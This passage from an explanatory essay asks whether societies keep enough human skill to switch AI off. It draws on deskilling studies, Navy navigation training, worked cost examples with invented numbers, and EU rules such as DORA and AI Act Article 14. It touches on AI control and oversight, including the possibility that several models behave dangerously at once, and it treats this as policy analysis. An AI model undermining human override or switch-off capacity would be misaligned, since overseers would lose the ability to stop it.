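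On this account, standby staff could let a society stop a dangerous system, but they would not be doing the everyday work that makes governments and firms need people. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to be a stopgap, because the more the rules cost firms, the more reason firms have to evade them. A country that adopted such rules on its own might also fall behind others.

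*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. An accident that led governments to ban a system would break that assumption at the time when people most needed their old skills.

### How strong the evidence of lost skill is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats competence as part of human autonomy, because people who can't understand or plan something themselves can't really choose it. The report draws on more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations. Its main example of lost skill is the Polish colonoscopy study, though it gives the fall in detection as 6% when it should be six percentage points.

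Its other evidence is about how people think and behave while they have AI. In a survey of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These findings support the worry that people will miss errors, but they don't show that people have lost the ability to work alone. Bengio and colleagues say that long-term evidence is lacking.

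*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out whole tasks for their users, and to the risk that the people who have to oversee them never develop the necessary skills.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that AI developers and researchers have overlooked deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, ten dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health, and the search found none on deskilling. It would have missed papers that used other words, but the gap is still striking. They suggest that companies focus on harms that regulators already police and that show up in a single reply, such as hate speech, whereas a skill fades over many conversations.

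Chalkidis and Søgaard propose public information campaigns, regulation, and assistants that ask users questions instead of always answering at once. The trials in which people learned more by asking for explanations give some support to such assistants. But Chalkidis and Søgaard also say the Polish study showed that AI made doctors worse, which its design could not establish.

### Calculators and other tools that replaced skills

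The Week's *‘Deskilling’* quotes an article in *The Atlantic* that argues for accepting the loss of skills, on the grounds that literacy weakened memory but gave people new powers of analysis, and calculators weakened mental arithmetic but let more people do maths.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research that supports this view. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. A third, of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, found that people who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Field evidence that generative AI harms people's unaided skills is limited by comparison, and much of it depends on the disputed Polish study.

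The evidence from earlier technologies is less reassuring than it looks. Older adults whose minds are still sharp may be more likely to use technology, which would explain the result for that group even if the technology didn't help them. The calculator studies took place in classrooms, where students were still learning maths from a teacher. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and declined faster over three years.

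Generative AI may also differ from earlier tools. A calculator does the arithmetic after a person has decided what to calculate, but a language model can also work out the approach and write the answer. The review says AI might do more harm for this reason, but that nobody has yet established that it does.

The best reply is that losing a skill matters less when the tool is easy to replace, whether or not AI weakens people's minds. Someone who has forgotten long division can replace a broken calculator cheaply, and no government is likely to withdraw every calculator at once. But a hospital that relies on AI may depend on one supplier, a network connection and a regulator's permission. The objection therefore holds for many uses of AI, such as drafting routine letters, but not for services that people need every day and that few suppliers can provide.

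### A second machine as the backup

Warships have a machine backup for satellite navigation. Tech Times' *How US Aircraft Carriers Navigate* (2026) describes the carriers' inertial navigation systems, which use gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out a ship's position from its own movement. They need no outside signal and work under cloud, when a navigator can't see the stars.

People also have a poor record when paired with a machine that outperforms them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. When the person was the stronger partner, the pair beat either one alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In a test of diagnostic reasoning, doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

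Most of these experiments used older and simpler systems, and they tested people working alongside AI, not taking over from it. But the diagnostic scores suggest that if a hospital's main AI failed, patients would do better with an equally good second AI than with a doctor working alone. *The Atlantic*, as quoted by The Week, compares human supervisors to lifeguards, who rarely have to act but must then act fast and well. An AI doesn't need regular practice to keep its skills.

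A second machine used as the backup may fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems each fail on 1% of days. If their failures are unrelated, both are down on 0.01% of days. If a tenth of the first system's failures have a cause that also stops the second, both are down on about 0.11% of days, or 11 times as often. The Airbus on Air France flight 447 had three speed probes, and ice blocked them together.

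Two AI services could fail together if they use the same data centres or have learned the same mistakes from similar training data. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its users could switch to other models, but another AI would be no backup if several leading models behaved dangerously in the same way.

People usually fail for different reasons than software does, so they can be a useful backup even when they are slower and less accurate. They also have to decide which machine to trust when two disagree. According to Tech Times, even an inertial system is accurate for long periods only if the crew configures and monitors it properly.

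The best machine backup for an AI is one that works on a different principle, such as a simple program with fixed rules. If such a backup can do the job, it is a better choice than an unpractised person. People matter most where no such machine exists, or where they would have to judge whether the machines are right.

### Too much work to do by hand

Without AI, the hypothetical benefits office could decide only a sixth of its claims. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do work that is "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". Some tasks exist only because machines can do them. A bank that checks every card payment for fraud in a fraction of a second never had staff who did this by hand, so it has no manual method to go back to.

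The reply is that a fallback does not have to do all the work. Irish hospitals cancelled outpatient appointments and kept emergency care going. The switch-off argument requires only that people can tolerate the consequences of switching AI off, and they may be able to tolerate weeks in which a service handles only urgent cases.

This reply depends on people being able to pick out the urgent cases without AI, which is itself a skill. If AI has sorted the claims for years, the staff may not know which families will run out of money first. The reply also fails if there are more urgent cases than people can handle. An organisation could prevent that by limiting how much urgent work it takes on, but it would then give up some of the benefit of AI every day to prepare for a rare failure. For the card payments, the bank would need a simpler program or a plan for accepting more fraud until the AI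 returned.

### When practice is worth its cost

Nobody can keep every skill in practice, so organisations need a way to choose. A simple test compares two yearly amounts. Practice is worth paying for if:

chance of failure in a year × harm a practised person would avert > yearly cost of practice

The harm averted is the difference between the harm if a practised person takes over and the harm if an unpractised person, a second machine or nobody does. The chance of failure should include days when the system runs but gives wrong results.

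Suppose an AI controls a water company's pumps and valves. The company's 20 operators each spend 24 hours a year practising manual control on a simulator, which costs €24,000 a year at €50 an hour. The AI fails for a day about once every ten years. Unpractised operators would then leave 10,000 homes without water, compared with 2,000 for practised operators. If a day without water costs each home €50, practice averts €400,000 of harm per failure.

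| Situation (all numbers invented) | Chance in a year | Harm averted | Average per year | Worth €24,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI fails for a day | 10% | €400,000 | €40,000 | Yes |
| The same, but a second machine takes over nine times out of ten | 1% | €400,000 | €4,000 | No |
| The company loses all AI for 60 days, and unpractised operators do not improve | 0.5% | €24 million | €120,000 | Yes |
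| The same, but unpractised operators catch up steadily over ten days | 0.5% | About €2 million | €10,000 | No |

The result depends heavily on how quickly people relearn and on the chance of a long withdrawal, and nobody knows either number well. Relearning speed accounts for the difference between the last two rows. If the chance of a long withdrawal were 0.1% a year instead of 0.5%, practice in the third situation would only break even.

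The test also shows why companies may practise too little. The water company pays for the training, but its customers bear most of the harm from a failure unless it has to compensate them. It could save €24,000 a year by ending the sessions, even though its customers would lose more than that on average. Regulators have a reason to step in when companies pay for practice that mainly protects other people.

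### What the Navy and the EU require

Public authorities have tried to require a fallback. US aviation rules require airline crews to practise particular manoeuvres by hand. The US Navy has similarly made sailors practise navigating by the sun and stars, which involves measuring a star's angle above the horizon with a sextant and working out the ship's position from printed tables.

SlashGear's *No Radar Or GPS* reports that the Navy reinstated this training in 2016. An enemy would probably attack satellite navigation early in a war. *Steering the Fleet*, from the US military's news service DVIDS, says the commander of the Navy's surface forces has ordered all ships crossing the open ocean to practise. The Navy also lengthened its course for ships' navigators from five weeks in 2025 to seven. Students learn to work by hand before they use electronic charts. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises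 the course, told DVIDS that this helps them recognise when a screen "doesn't look right". That would be valuable if an enemy sent false satellite signals, because the display would keep working.

In 2022 the assault ship USS Essex sailed 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego without electronic navigation. According to SlashGear, the crew needed some time to adjust, then kept the ship within one nautical mile of its intended position for most of the five days. The voyage shows that a crew can still do this, but not how well an average crew would manage without warning. The Navy's policy of practising is worth the effort, because an attack on satellite navigation is likely in a war and would do great harm, and ships can practise on voyages they are making anyway.

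The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers suppliers of computing services, which can include AI. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a documented plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. The firm must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house.

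DORA doesn't require staff to be able to do the work by hand, so a bank could comply by planning to move from one AI supplier to another. That would protect it if a supplier went bankrupt or raised its prices, but not if the bank had to stop using AI altogether.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require that anyone be able to do the work once the AI has been stopped.

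These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Measure | What it requires | Could a second AI satisfy it? | Position in October 2026 |
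|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy order | Crews practise navigating by the sun and stars on ocean crossings | No | In place, according to a July 2026 report |
| DORA | Financial firms have tested plans for leaving suppliers of critical services | Yes | Applies since January 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee, override and stop high-risk AI | No, but nobody has to be able to do the work by hand | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

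Critics doubt that oversight rules achieve even their own aims. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. The survey concluded that people largely cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies create a false sense of security. Other researchers have made the same criticism of Article 14. The review recommends measurable standards instead, such as how many errors overseers catch and whether they have kept up their skills. An organisation could measure the first by planting known errors in the AI's output.

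The voluntary *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) comes closer to the switch-off argument than Article 14 does. It asks developers to document how to shut down all or part of an AI application, check which other processes rely on it, and prepare measures to offset the effects of a shutdown. These could include trained staff, but don't have to.

### Disagreements about facts and values

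Better measurements could settle some of this dispute. If people relearned most skills within days, organisations could practise much less. If AI services from different companies rarely failed together, a second supplier would be an adequate backup for most purposes. Testing people without AI over several years would show whether using it erodes skills that calculators left intact.

The chance that a society will have to give up AI altogether, or for a long time, is much harder to estimate because it has never happened. The 2026 withdrawals affected only a few models. People who think advanced AI could become dangerous put the chance much higher than those who see it as ordinary software. In the water company's case, a fivefold difference in that estimate was enough to change the answer.

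Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. One is whether today's patients should bear a risk to benefit later ones, for example when trainees practise colonoscopy without detection software. Someone who believes a hospital owes every patient the best care available that day will reject this training even if it saves more lives in the long run.

People also disagree on how much to pay to avoid a very rare disaster. The cost test multiplies harm by probability, so it gives the same weight to a certain loss of €1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 billion. A government might reasonably spend more to prevent the second, because a country may not recover from it.

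People also value skill and control for their own sake. Chalkidis and Søgaard count losing the satisfaction of mastery as a harm, while *The Atlantic* warns against sentimentality about hard-won skills that have become obsolete. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss if people could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends, even if living standards did not fall. The cost test counts only the harm that practised people avert when a system fails, so it leaves out both losses. Proof that the water company's operators could relearn their work in ten days might justify cutting their training, but it would not address Kulveit and colleagues' worry about the years when the AI works perfectly.
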